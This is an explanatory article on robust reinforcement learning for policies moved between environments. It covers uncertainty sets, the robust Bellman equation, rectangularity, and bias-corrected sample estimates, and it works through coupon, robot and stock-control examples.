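# Robust reinforcement learning for policies moved to new settings: robots, promotions and recommendation

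## Why a policy learned in one place can fail in another

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts learns to choose the actions that bring more reward. Engineers use it to teach robots to walk, and firms have applied it to online advertising. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to an action. A policy that does well in its training environment may do badly in one that differs only a little. Robust reinforcement learning tries to prevent this by training the policy to perform well across a set of altered environments.

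### States, actions and rewards

Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the basic loop in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*. At each decision time, the agent (the learning program) observes the state of its environment and selects an action. It then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. For a walking robot, the state might be the joint angles and the tilt of the body, the action a set of motor commands, and the reward the distance covered minus a penalty for falling. For a promotions engine, the software a retailer uses to decide who gets which discount, decision times are further apart. The state is what the retailer knows about a shopper, the action is an offer (or no offer), and the reward is the profit from whatever the shopper then buys.

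Most of the theory assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution of rewards for each state and action, and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. Defining the state to include the entire history always satisfies this condition, though such a state may be too large to use.

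The usual yardstick for a policy π is its expected discounted return, also called its value:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in state s ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the effective planning horizon is about ten steps. Gazi and colleagues also interpret γ in this formula as the probability that the process continues after each step rather than stopping.

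The best achievable value, V*, satisfies the Bellman equation, which Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, take as their starting point before they make it robust:

V*(s) = max over a of { E[r(s, a)] + γ · E[V*(s′)] }, with s′ distributed according to p(· | s, a)

The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. State values therefore depend on the transition probabilities. If those probabilities change, the values change too, and the action that was best may no longer be.

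A problem that lasts a single step is a contextual bandit. For example, a customer arrives, the system picks an offer, and the customer either buys or does not. The choice of offer does not affect who arrives next. Many promotion problems have roughly this form.

### The assumption behind the training

Trial and error is expensive on real robots and real customers, so policies often learn from a simulator or a log of past decisions instead. A simulator is a program that returns a next state and a reward for any state and action. Learning from a log without further interaction is called offline learning. *Finite-Sample Regret Bound for Distributionally Robust Offline Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studies the case in which some other policy made the logged decisions, as when a retailer has years of records from its old discount rules.

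Whatever the source, it fixes a nominal environment with transition probabilities p₀, and training looks for the policy with the highest value under p₀. That calculation doesn't account for where the policy will run. Wang and colleagues say existing algorithms implicitly assume that the training and deployment environments are the same. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) make the same criticism about policies for offers, prices and advertisements in *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, calling the assumption "often false".

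Sometimes the conditions in which a policy is used are close enough to its training conditions for it to work well. Gazi and colleagues give the example of the program that beat champion players at the car-racing game Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation and then deployed it as a fixed controller. The simulator was accurate, and the rules and physics stayed the same from race to race. The opponents did change, so the developers had trained the program against a varied population of them.

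Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Q-Learning*, distinguish two ways in which the training environment can differ from the one where the policy is used. The simulator may be wrong about the real environment, and its makers can't correct the error because they don't know where it is. Or the policy may have been trained in a real environment, but that environment has since changed or the policy has been moved to another one.

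Small differences between two settings compound over repeated decisions. Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance of falling at each step on the laboratory floor and a 1% chance on a slightly slicker one. Its chance of staying upright for a hundred steps is about 90% in the laboratory and about 37% on the new floor.

### The practical argument and its source

Zhou and colleagues warn that a robot trained to walk or fold laundry in one environment "can fail catastrophically" in a slightly different one, where the terrain has changed a little or the garment lies in another position. Later papers repeat this warning, and Wang and colleagues add a commercial example to it. A company trains a personalised promotions engine on browsing data from one region, then uses it in a new market with a similar but not identical population. Liu and colleagues give a version of this example with a content recommendation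 engine.

The commercial example is a plausible hypothetical with no citation. Wang and colleagues make a stronger claim about robots, that a particular kind of failure happens, and they cite a 2015 news story by Kate Drew, which they list under NBC News.

Drew (2015), in *A robot teaching itself to walk like a human toddler*, wrote for CNBC about Darwin, a humanoid robot in Pieter Abbeel's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. Drew writes that robots walk well on flat ground but often cannot adapt to a step or a slope. The article also recalls that nearly all the robots failed at that year's DARPA Robotics Challenge, an obstacle course modelled on disaster sites. Neither passage is about a policy learned by reinforcement learning, which Drew presents as a remedy that might free robots from rigid programming. Darwin falls because it is still learning, and the article does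 not describe anyone training it on one terrain and testing it on another, so it offers no direct evidence that a learned policy can fail in a new setting.

The DARPA Robotics Challenge would be weak evidence in any case, because its robots relied partly on human operators. Quartz's *Scientists built an AI robot that’s figuring life out* describes them as only semi-autonomous and sometimes under remote control, and MIT Technology Review reported that Gill Pratt, who organised the contest for DARPA, thought their automation was still quite limited. Atkeson, Benzun and colleagues (2018), in *What happened at the DARPA robotics challenge finals*, concluded from the teams' own reports that reducing operator errors was the most cost-effective way to improve the robots' performance.

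The other two references in the sentence do not support its claim either. For walking, it cites *Finding Locally Optimal, Collision-Free Trajectories with Sequential Convex Optimization* (Schulman, Ho and colleagues, 2013), which computes motions, including foot placements for the Atlas humanoid, by optimisation without trial-and-error learning. For laundry, it cites 2010 work on a towel-folding robot that found its grasp points from geometric cues in camera images. So none of the sentence's references documents a reinforcement-learning policy failing after a small change.

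The claim may still be true, and better support for it came from the same Berkeley laboratory. Mordatch, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Combining Model-Based Policy Search with Online Model Learning*, explain that they did not let a neural network directly command the joint torques of their Darwin robot because small differences between the simulated and physical robot, or between trials, can grow until the robot falls. Even an added battery or a slight change in ground friction would require different torques. They do not report how often the robot fell. Their evidence on delay is firmer. Signals to and from Darwin arrive about 40 to 60 milliseconds late, and policies trained without that delay quickly lost their balance, both on the physical robot and in a simulation that included the delay. The training combined trajectory optimisation with neural-network regression, so it is reinforcement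 learning only in a loose sense. The general problem was familiar by then. Christiano, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Transfer from Simulation to Real World through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model*, write that a policy that succeeds in simulation often does not work on a real robot, although the gist of its behaviour often remains valid.

A more recent experiment with learned walking shows how much the match between training and test can matter. *Evaluating Robots Like Human Infants* (2025) compares training regimens for a simulated Cassie, a two-legged robot. Controllers trained only on the test obstacle, for 20,000 iterations, did markedly better on it than controllers trained for 110,000 iterations on varied terrain, even when that terrain included the test obstacle. This is evidence about specialisation more than fragility, because the comparison doesn't test how badly a specialist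 does on an obstacle that is new to it.

Results for laundry are mixed, and they come from robots that imitate recorded motions, a different method from reinforcement learning but with a similar weakness. *Simple-to-Complex Structured Demonstrations for Vision-Language-Action Learning* (2026) reports attempts in which the robot hesitates or stops with the towel half folded. This happens when the cloth slips, wrinkles or hangs from a slightly different grasp point, because the training data rarely cover the resulting shapes. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes the same problem in learned manipulation generally. Even a minor shift, which may be hard to notice, can put a policy in situations its training data did not prepare it for. However, *Motion Switching with Sensory and Instruction Signals by designing Dynamical Systems* (2017) describes a garment-folding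 robot that completed all of its 24 trials with the object in positions absent from its training. According to Zhou and colleagues, a very similar change can be catastrophic. Whether a small change causes failure seems to depend on the task, the data and the type of change.

### Three kinds of shift

A perturbation is any change from the nominal environment, whether in its dynamics, rewards, observations, actions or timing. Darwin's signal delay, for example, is a perturbation of timing. Three kinds of change have their own names.

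Dynamics shift is a change in p(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state given the current state and action. For example, when the Darwin robot carries a battery on its back, the same torque at the same joint angle produces a different movement.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of customers or situations that the policy meets, while each kind of customer responds as before. Concept drift, which marketing researchers often call "concept shift", is a change in the response itself, so the same kind of customer, given the same offer, now behaves differently. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a company that experienced both at once while trying to predict churn, the loss of customers. A marketing campaign changed the mix of customers, which is covariate shift. Meanwhile, receiving more promotional emails had once been a sign that a customer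 was likely to leave, but it became a sign that the customer was likely to stay, which is concept drift, and the model's accuracy fell substantially.

The two call for different remedies, as an invented example shows. Suppose a retailer earns the following profit per shopper:

| | No coupon | Coupon |
|---|---|---|
| Regular shopper | $10 | $8 |
| Occasional shopper | $2 | $5 |

Regular shoppers would buy without a coupon, so the best policy sends coupons only to occasional shoppers. In the original market, where 80% of shoppers are regulars, this policy earns $9.00 per shopper. In a new market where only 30% are regulars, it earns $6.50. This change in the mix of shoppers, a covariate shift, lowers the average, but the policy is still the best one available.

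Now suppose the engine cannot tell the two groups apart and must treat everyone alike. At home it earns more by sending no coupons ($8.40) than by sending them to everyone ($7.40). If it keeps sending none in the new market, it earns $4.40, when coupons for everyone would earn $5.90. Covariate shift therefore hurts a policy that lacks the information to separate the groups. It can also hurt a policy whose training data held too few occasional shoppers to learn from. Concept drift is harder to avoid because it can hurt even an engine that separates the groups perfectly. If occasional shoppers abroad bring in $1 with a coupon and $2 without, that engine makes the wrong choice for every one of them.

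Such losses occur in practice. *Targeting Prospective Customers* (Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis, 2020) compared methods for choosing which prospective customers should get a promotion, and found that model-driven methods lost their advantage under problems such as covariate shift and concept shift. These methods extract more information from the training data, so their performance drops more when the data don't match the setting where the policy is used.

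### Preparing beforehand or changing afterwards

There are two broad responses. Designers can train a robust policy to withstand perturbations they choose beforehand and keep it fixed after deployment, or they can use an adaptive policy, which keeps changing as evidence comes in from the new environment. A fixed policy can still react to events. For example, a robot whose policy takes recent history as input may shorten its stride after a slip, even though the policy itself stays the same.

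Mordatch and colleagues combined a fixed neural network with an adaptive model to control the Darwin robot. The network stays as it was in simulation and specifies only the next target joint positions and velocities. A simple linear model of the robot's body, updated at every control step, is used to calculate the commands that should produce them. Adding a battery to the robot changes the linear model's estimates but not the network. The researchers demonstrated leaning and reaching on the physical robot, but showed balancing on a tilting base only in simulation because Darwin lacked force sensors in its feet.

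In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), an algorithm first builds a large repertoire of gaits for an undamaged legged robot on flat ground. The robot is then damaged in one of six ways and placed on a slope in simulation, where it tries gaits from the repertoire and finds one faster than 0.2 metres per second in fewer than 15 tests. Flat-ground training was enough here, as long as the robot could test several gaits on the slope.

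Failed attempts can have lasting consequences. Gazi and colleagues discuss phone apps that learn when to send a person a health prompt, and note that badly chosen prompts can lead the person to delete the app, which ends the learning. Adaptation also needs feedback, which is often missing. The company with the churn problem could keep revising its model because it continued to see data from after the change. A retailer on its first day in a new country has no local responses to learn from, so its first offers have to come from a policy chosen beforehand.

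## Choosing actions for the worst case in a set of environments

A retailer entering a new country may assume that shoppers there respond roughly as shoppers do at home, which leaves a set of possible environments. Robust reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected return across this set. It uses a robust Markov decision process, an MDP with an uncertainty set of transition probabilities in place of the single nominal p₀.

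### The robust Bellman equation

For an uncertainty set U, the problem is:

max over π of { min over P in U of E_P[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in state s ] }

Authors often describe this as a game between a controller, who picks the policy, and an adversary, who knows the policy and picks the environment where it performs worst. The adversary is only a convenient way to talk about the minimum, so using the description doesn't require believing that the new country is hostile.

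Comparing every policy with every environment would be hopeless, since even a problem with 20 states and 5 actions has about 95 trillion deterministic policies. The Bellman equation spares an ordinary MDP this search. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, developed a robust version, which works when each state-action pair has its own separate set P(s, a) of possible next-state distributions:

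V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over p in P(s, a) of E_p[V(s′)] }

This equation differs from the ordinary one only in its inner minimum. To solve it, one starts from any guess at the values, computes the right-hand side for every state, and uses the results as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls below 1% of its original size within 44 rounds. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the same rate for the ordinary equation.

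Taking the best action in each state then gives an optimal robust policy. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that one deterministic policy is best from every starting state. That policy therefore stays optimal under a covariate shift that changes only the mix of starting customers.

Iyengar, Nilim and El Ghaoui were concerned with estimation error rather than robots on new ground. Analysts estimate transition probabilities from limited records and then optimise as if the estimates were exact. Earlier work, such as Satia and Lave's in 1973, had studied transition probabilities confined within fixed bounds. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui objected that such bounds can describe statistical uncertainty badly, produce very conservative policies and add a lot of computation.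 They preferred sets based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Later work on moving policies between environments adopted both the equation and the sets.

### Reducing the minimum to one number

The KL divergence measures how far a distribution p lies from the nominal distribution q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(s′) · log( p(s′) / q(s′) )

The KL divergence D(p‖q), computed here with natural logarithms, is zero when the distributions p and q are identical and grows as they become more different. A KL set of radius δ contains every p with D(p‖q) ≤ δ.

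Finding the worst p in this set looks laborious, because a problem with a thousand possible next states has a thousand unknown probabilities. Convex duality, a standard way of exchanging one optimisation problem for another, leaves a single unknown number α:

min over p of E_p[V] = max over α ≥ 0 of { −α · log E_q[ e^(−V/α) ] − αδ }

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, the technical report that preceded the journal article, derives this by putting a price α on divergence. The adversary now minimises E_p[V] + α(D(p‖q) − δ), with no separate limit on D. Setting the derivative for each probability to zero gives the worst distribution:

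p(s′) = q(s′) · e^(−V(s′)/α) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The adversary starts from the nominal distribution q and shifts weight towards states with low values. The larger α is, the weaker this shift and the closer p stays to q. Substituting this p into the penalised problem leaves an expression in α alone, and the best α maximises it.

The only expectation on the right-hand side of the dual is under q, so an algorithm can learn a robust policy from a nominal simulator or a log of past decisions without sampling from the bad environments.

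Nilim and El Ghaoui find α by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval in which it can lie, and conclude that robustness comes at "practically no extra computing cost". Iyengar's timings, for a related set based on the chi-squared divergence, are less favourable. On random problems with 500 states, the robust calculation needed about as many rounds as the ordinary one but took nearly twice as long. With 2,000 states, it took 650 seconds, compared with 136 for the ordinary one. Iyengar calls these results preliminary and the code unoptimised.

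### Two coupons

A retailer can send a customer one of two coupons. Coupon A earns $10 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise. Coupon B always earns $4. Under the nominal model, A is better because its expected earnings are $5, compared with $4 for B.

The uncertainty here is about the reward and not the next state. Wang and colleagues (2023) deal with this by putting a second KL set around the reward distribution, with a dual of the same form. At δ = 0.1, coupon A's chance of earning the $10 can be any p that satisfies

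p · log(p/0.5) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/0.5) ≤ 0.1

The lowest such p is about 0.28, so A's worst-case value is about $2.80. The dual gives the same answer. For coupon A, the expression to maximise is −α · log(0.5 + 0.5e^(−10/α)) − 0.1α. It equals 2.33 at α = 5 and 2.38 at α = 20, and peaks at 2.80 when α is about 10.6. For coupon B, the expression is 4 − 0.1α, which has a maximum of 4 at α = 0. The robust choice is therefore B, because its worst-case value is $4, compared with about $2.80 for A.

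A's worst-case value drops to $4 when p reaches 0.4, at a divergence of about 0.02. A retailer should send A if the radius δ is smaller than that and B if it is larger. Once δ reaches log 2, about 0.69, the set includes an environment where A never earns anything, so A's worst-case value is zero.

In the nominal environment, sending B earns $1 less than the $5 that A would earn. This loss is the price of robustness, but sending B also raises the worst case from $2.80 to $4. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how likely the bad environments are, which the model does not specify.

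Iyengar measured the same trade-off in randomly generated stopping problems, where the only decision is when to stop and collect a reward. With sets built at 95% confidence, the robust policies earned roughly 15% less than the ordinary ones in the nominal environment, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case. That worst case was the minimum over the same set that the robust policies were computed for, so the size of the gain doesn't predict the gain in a real environment. Iyengar suggests that the two kinds of policy differed in only a few critical states.

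Now let the retailer face the same choice every period with a discount factor of 0.9. There is only one state, and it always leads back to itself. The robust Bellman equation becomes

V = max{2.80, 4} + 0.9V

which gives V = 40. Every figure in the one-step problem has simply grown tenfold. Always sending A is worth $50 nominally and $28 in the worst case, and always sending B is worth $40 in both.

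### Outcomes that the nominal model rules out

Coupon B is worth $4 at δ = 0.1 and would still be worth $4 at δ = 100. It looks perfectly safe because of the choice of set. The formula for the worst distribution multiplies each nominal probability by a factor, so an outcome with nominal probability zero stays at zero whatever the radius. Wang and colleagues include this condition, called absolute continuity, in their definition of the set.

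Suppose that tills in the new country reject coupon B one time in five, and the sale is lost. B then earns $3.20 on average, but no KL set around the nominal model contains this environment, because B never fails in the nominal model. The retailer could have allowed for failure by giving it a small nominal probability. If B fails 1% of the time nominally, the adversary can raise this to about 8% at δ = 0.1, which lowers B's worst-case value to about $3.68. A KL set can make a rare event several times more likely, but it cannot add an event that has zero nominal probability, such as a slip in a simulator where the robot's foot never slips.

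The chi-squared divergence, Σ (p(s′) − q(s′))² / q(s′), has the same limitation, because it is infinite if p puts any probability on a state where q is zero. Total variation avoids this limitation because it lets probability move to any state in the model. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q, which equals the amount of probability that must move to turn q into p.

The one-number searches in Chen and colleagues' monograph make the difference visible. Write [V]_c for the values with everything above a cut-off c lowered to c. The worst-case expectations are then:

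Total variation: max over c of { E_q[[V]_c] − δ · (c − lowest V in any state) }

Chi-squared: max over c of { E_q[[V]_c] − √(δ · Var_q([V]_c)) }

In both formulas, c ranges between the lowest and highest values of V. The total variation formula includes the lowest value of V across all states, even if the nominal distribution q gives that state zero probability. The chi-squared formula contains only an average and a variance under q, so a state with zero probability under q cannot affect it.

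A Wasserstein set also allows new outcomes, but it accounts for how far away they are. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest total of probability moved times the distance it moves needed to turn one into the other. This definition requires choosing a distance between any two outcomes. For the coupons, the natural choice is the difference in dollars.

The table gives worst-case values at a radius of 0.1, assuming that either coupon can earn $0, $4 or $10.

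| Set | Can include outcomes with zero nominal probability? | Coupon A | Coupon B | Radius at which B overtakes A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | No | $2.80 | $4.00 | 0.02 |
| Chi-squared | No | $3.42 | $4.00 | 0.04 |
| Total variation | Yes | $4.00 | $3.60 | 0.17 |
| Wasserstein, in dollars | Yes | $4.90 | $3.90 | Never |

A radius of 0.1 means something different in each row, so the table does not show which sets are more cautious. An inequality that Iyengar uses to build a larger set around a KL set allows a fairer comparison. It implies that every distribution within a KL divergence of 0.1 is also within a total variation of about 0.22. At that total variation radius, A's worst-case value is $2.76, almost the same as with the KL set, while B's drops from $4 to $3.11. B still has the higher worst-case value, but by a much smaller margin. Nearly all of the difference between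 the two sets comes from outcomes that the KL set leaves out.

The last row of the table follows from measuring distance in dollars. Lowering either coupon's average by $1 uses up exactly $1 of the radius, so both coupons lose the same amount and A stays ahead until neither earns anything. With another measure, B could overtake A.

For robots, a Wasserstein set can be more natural than a KL set. If the simulator always puts the foot down at exactly the same point, a KL set excludes a landing one centimetre away as well as a landing on the ceiling. With distance measured in metres, a small Wasserstein set freely allows the nearby landing but limits the ceiling landing to a very small probability. Neither set, nor any other, covers an outcome missing from the model's list of possible outcomes, such as a coupon fraud that costs a retailer $20 when the lowest payoff listed is zero.

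### Separate choices at every state and action

The robust Bellman equation requires each state-action pair to have its own set, so that the adversary's choice at one pair never restricts its choice at another. This property is called (s, a)-rectangularity. Iyengar adapted the idea from Epstein and Schneider's work in economics on decisions under unknown probabilities.

The problem can be solved backwards if the adversary's choice of environment in one state or step doesn't restrict its choices in others. In a two-step problem, one can first find the lowest value obtainable from each state at the second step, then find the worst distribution over those states at the first step. That lowest value is all one needs to know about the future from each state. If the choices were linked, the worst environment for one second-step state might rule out the worst environment for another, and combining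 their separate minima would then overstate the danger.

Iyengar gives an example of such an overstatement with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, first reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. Suppose that between 9 and 45 of the balls are blue. The chance of red is one third in every case, but a rectangular adversary can use a different urn at each stage:

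- At the first stage it assumes 9 blue balls, so the chance that the ball is not green is 39/90, or 43%.
- At the second it assumes 45 blue balls, so the chance that a ball known not to be green is red is 30/75, or 40%.

Multiplying the two gives a 17% chance of red, which is about half the true figure and impossible for any single urn. Iyengar still thinks rectangularity is often appropriate for problems with a fixed number of steps, because the sources of uncertainty in different periods are typically independent.

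The same thing happens with physical quantities. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) deliberately use non-rectangular sets built from physical parameters in *RRLS*, a suite of simulated tests for robust methods. In one task, a humanoid has to stand up with a torso mass between 0.1 and 16.0 in the simulator's units, and that mass is the same in every posture. A rectangular set with the same range would let the torso become heavy whenever the robot pushed upwards and light whenever weight would have steadied it.

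*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses stock control to show another way an adversary can be too powerful. Each day a shop orders stock and then meets an uncertain demand. An (s, a)-rectangular adversary can make demand low after a large order and high after a small one, even though customers don't know what the shop ordered. Wang and colleagues suggest a weaker adversary that must choose the distribution of demand for each stock level before it sees the order. The set of environments available to this adversary is called s-rectangular.

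Suppose the shop orders one unit or three, demand is one unit or three, and each unit of shortage or surplus costs $2. An adversary that sees the order always picks the other number, so the shop loses $4 either way. If the adversary must set demand before seeing the order, the shop can toss a coin to choose its order, which makes its expected loss $2 at either level of demand. Under s-rectangularity, the best policy may need to be random in this way, a result that Wang and colleagues credit to Wiesemann and co-authors.

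### Whether the environment can change

A time-varying adversary can choose new transition probabilities every time the policy returns to the same state and action, while a static adversary chooses them only once. The time-varying model suits a market in which rivals keep changing their prices. The static model suits a move to a country where shoppers behave differently from those at home but their behavior does not change over time.

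Iyengar's example is a network in which each node must decide where to send traffic next. On roads, conditions may well have changed by the time a vehicle returns to the same junction. In a data network, traffic returns to a node so quickly that conditions are likely to be the same, so a time-varying adversary makes less sense.

Static uncertainty is statistically more convenient because it is easier to build an uncertainty set from data when the process doesn't change. But Nilim and El Ghaoui found the static problem hard to solve over a fixed number of steps, so they estimate the set as if the environment were static, then solve the time-varying problem as a cautious approximation. In discounted problems, the gap between the static and time-varying problems shrinks geometrically as the number of steps grows, and disappears over an infinite horizon. Iyengar proves that if a policy always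 responds to a state in the same way, its worst-case value is the same against static and time-varying adversaries, because the time-varying adversary gains nothing by changing its choice.

For (s, a)-rectangular sets, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed that giving a policy memory can't raise its worst-case value, even when the environment is static and the policy could learn which one it is in. Iyengar had earlier remarked, without proof, that responding to each state in the same way is not optimal against a static adversary. In the coupon example, a retailer could send coupon A for a while and count how often it earns $10. But if the true chance is 0.28, the retailer can do no better than to send B from the start and earn $40, so learning can't guarantee more than that. Learning could still bring in more money when the true chance is 0.5, but the guarantee doesn't reflect that gain because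 it covers only the worst case.

With other sets memory can matter a great deal. In an example from the same paper, a controller repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 and the other to a loss of 1, after which the controller returns to the start. There are two possible environments, which differ only in which action is the good one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst-case value depends on what the adversary can do:

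- If it chooses separately for each action, it can make both of them bad, and the value is −4.74.
- If it must choose one of the two environments but can switch between visits, the controller can do no better than toss a coin each time, and the value is 0.
- If it must choose one environment and keep to it, the controller can pick an action at random once, see what happens, and take the good action ever after. This is worth 3.84.

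The robust Bellman equation gives 0 for the two environments, so it misses what a controller can gain by learning in the static case. Wang and colleagues checked 36 combinations of controller and adversary and found that the equation gives the right value in all but five. In those five, the controller can exploit something the adversary cannot change or observe. If the set also included mixtures of the two environments, the adversary could choose one in which each action is good half the time. The controller would then have nothing to learn, and the value would be 0 again.

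For static environments of this kind, Wang and colleagues propose a policy that first tries every action in every state and then acts on what it has learned. As the discount factor approaches 1, the policy's shortfall becomes negligible relative to the length of the horizon. The proof requires that the controller can always get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover a robot that breaks when it falls or a customer who leaves for good.

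A real environment may have hidden variables, such as a motor's temperature or a shopper's recent purchases elsewhere. To a controller that cannot see them, the same state and action seem to have different consequences depending on what happened earlier. Wang and colleagues recommend modelling this with an adversary whose choices can depend on the whole history, which makes it stronger than any of those above. With (s, a)-rectangular sets, this extra power does not change the worst-case value, so the same equation still applies.

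### When the guarantee holds

If the deployment environment lies in the uncertainty set, the robust policy's expected return there is at least the value given by the robust Bellman equation. For a rectangular set, this condition requires the true next-state distribution to lie in P(s, a) for every state the policy reaches and every action it takes there. If even one distribution falls outside its set, the guarantee no longer holds, though the policy may still perform well.

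The set is rarely certain to contain the true environment. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes a method that builds the set from past observations so that it contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, and the worst-case guarantee then holds with that probability. This accounts for estimation error in the environment that produced the observations. More data from the home market shrink the set but do not make a new market more similar, so the radius for the new market also has to reflect the expected difference between the two.

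The guarantee also holds only if the states and actions are the same in both places and the reward measures what the designer wants. The nominal distributions must be known and the equation solved accurately. In practice the distributions and the solution are both approximate, and the number of samples needed to make the errors small depends on the type of set.

Finally, the guarantee applies to average earnings per customer. Suppose the retailer has a third coupon, which earns $100 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At δ = 0.1, the adversary can cut that probability to about 0.046, which makes the worst-case average about $4.60. This is more than coupon B's certain $4, so the robust policy sends the third coupon, even though about 95 of every 100 customers would bring in nothing in the worst environment.

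## Learning a worst-case policy from samples

Solving the robust Bellman equation requires the nominal distributions, which are usually unknown. A retailer has only a log of past offers, and a roboticist has a simulator that returns one next state at a time. Replacing the target in an ordinary learning algorithm with the worst-case target gives the wrong answer when the algorithm has only samples.

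### Why the sample average is biased

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of Q-values. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After seeing a reward r and a next state s′, the algorithm moves the entry a small step η towards a target:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − η) · Q(s, a) + η · [ r + γ · max over b of Q(s′, b) ]

Each target is noisy, but its average over many draws equals the right-hand side of the ordinary Bellman equation, so the errors cancel out. The algorithm is called "model-free" because it never estimates the transition probabilities.

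The errors don't cancel in the robust version, because the dual form of the worst-case expectation contains the logarithm of an average, and the logarithm of a sample average is a biased estimate. Coupon A, which earns $10 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing, has a worst-case value of about $2.80 at a KL radius of 0.1. Suppose the retailer doesn't know the probability and uses observed frequencies instead.

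After one customer, the observed frequency of the $10 outcome is either 100% or 0%. A KL set around a distribution that gives one outcome all the probability contains only that distribution, so the estimate is either $10 or $0. It averages $5, which is the ordinary value without robustness. After two customers, the estimate is $10 a quarter of the time, $0 a quarter of the time and $2.80 otherwise, which averages $3.90. After four customers, the average is $3.23. The estimate is never too low on average, because the worst-case value is a convex function of the nominal distribution.

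### Correcting the bias with a random number of samples

Liu and colleagues removed this bias with multilevel Monte Carlo, a technique that adds randomly chosen corrections to a crude estimate. Wang and colleagues (2023) kept the idea but changed how often large samples occur. For each state and action, the estimate takes four steps:

1. Draw a random level N, which equals n with probability g(1 − g)ⁿ.
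2. Draw 2^(N+1) samples from the simulator.
3. Compute the worst-case value from all the samples, from the odd-numbered ones and from the even-numbered ones. The correction is the value from all the samples minus the average of the other two.
4. Divide the correction by the probability of the level drawn, and add it to the first sample.

For coupon A, the first sample averages $5.00. The correction at level 0 compares two samples with one and averages −$1.10. At level 1 it compares four samples with two and averages −$0.67. Dividing each correction by the probability of its level makes up for how rarely that level occurs, so the expected estimate is 5.00 − 1.10 − 0.67 − …, which converges to the correct $2.80.

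A single estimate can be far off. With g = 5/8, a sample of $10 followed by one of $0 gives 10 + (2.80 − 5)/0.625, or about $6.48. The opposite order gives −$3.52, although the coupon can't lose money. Q-learning tolerates such noise because it averages over many updates. The algorithm makes one estimate of this kind for the reward and another for the value of the next state, and uses their discounted sum as its target.

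The choice of g matters because each level uses twice as many samples as the one before but is only (1 − g) times as likely. The expected number of samples is

2g + 4g(1 − g) + 8g(1 − g)² + …

and this sum is finite only if g is greater than 1/2. Liu and colleagues chose g below 1/2. Every update then finishes, but the occasional enormous draw makes the expected number of samples infinite. If g is too large, on the other hand, the algorithm divides some corrections by such tiny probabilities that the variance becomes infinite. Wang and colleagues therefore keep g between 1/2 and 3/4. At their choice of 5/8, an update needs five reward samples and five next-state samples on average for each state and action.

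### How much data the guarantee requires

Liu and colleagues proved that their algorithm eventually converges. Wang and colleagues were the first to bound the expected number of samples for a model-free robust method. With S states and A actions, the bound is, up to constants, logarithms and the square of the largest reward:

S · A / [ (1 − γ)⁵ · ε² · p⁶ · δ⁴ ]

- S · A is the number of entries in the table. Doubling it doubles the bound.
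- 1/(1 − γ) is the planning horizon. Going from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 100,000.
- ε is the error allowed in the Q-values. Halving it quadruples the bound.
- p is the smallest nonzero probability of any reward or next state in the nominal model. Halving it multiplies the bound by 64. Some dependence is unavoidable, because the algorithm has to see a rare outcome before it can allow for an adversary that makes it common.
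- δ is the radius of the KL sets. Halving it multiplies the bound by 16.

The bound on the data needed goes to infinity as δ shrinks to zero. This is odd, because the robust problem then turns into the ordinary one, which needs only a finite amount. Wang and colleagues suspected a weakness in the proof, and in their tests the speed of convergence barely changed with δ when δ was small. On a four-state problem designed to be hard for Q-learning, the error grew with the horizon at a rate that implies the data needed grows with the fourth power of the horizon, rather than the fifth power in the bound.

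In their other test, Wang and colleagues used a stock-control problem. A shop can hold up to seven units and faces a daily demand of zero to seven units, each equally likely. Placing an order costs 3, each unit left over costs 1 and each lost sale costs 2. They ran 300 trials of 5,000 iterations, with δ = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.7. For the same number of samples, g = 5/8 gave smaller and less variable errors than the earlier design with g = 0.499. The errors are distances from the correct robust Q-values, so the test measures how well the algorithm learns and not how the shop would fare if demand changed.

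The stock-control test is also outside the theorem's scope, because the theorem requires 1 − e^(−δ) ≤ p/2. The rarest outcome has probability 1/8, so the condition holds only for δ up to about 0.065. The hard four-state problem violates the condition too, by a smaller margin. Wang and colleagues need the condition to make the dual differentiable, and they conjecture that the same bound holds without it. Convergence in these tests is consistent with the conjecture but doesn't prove it.

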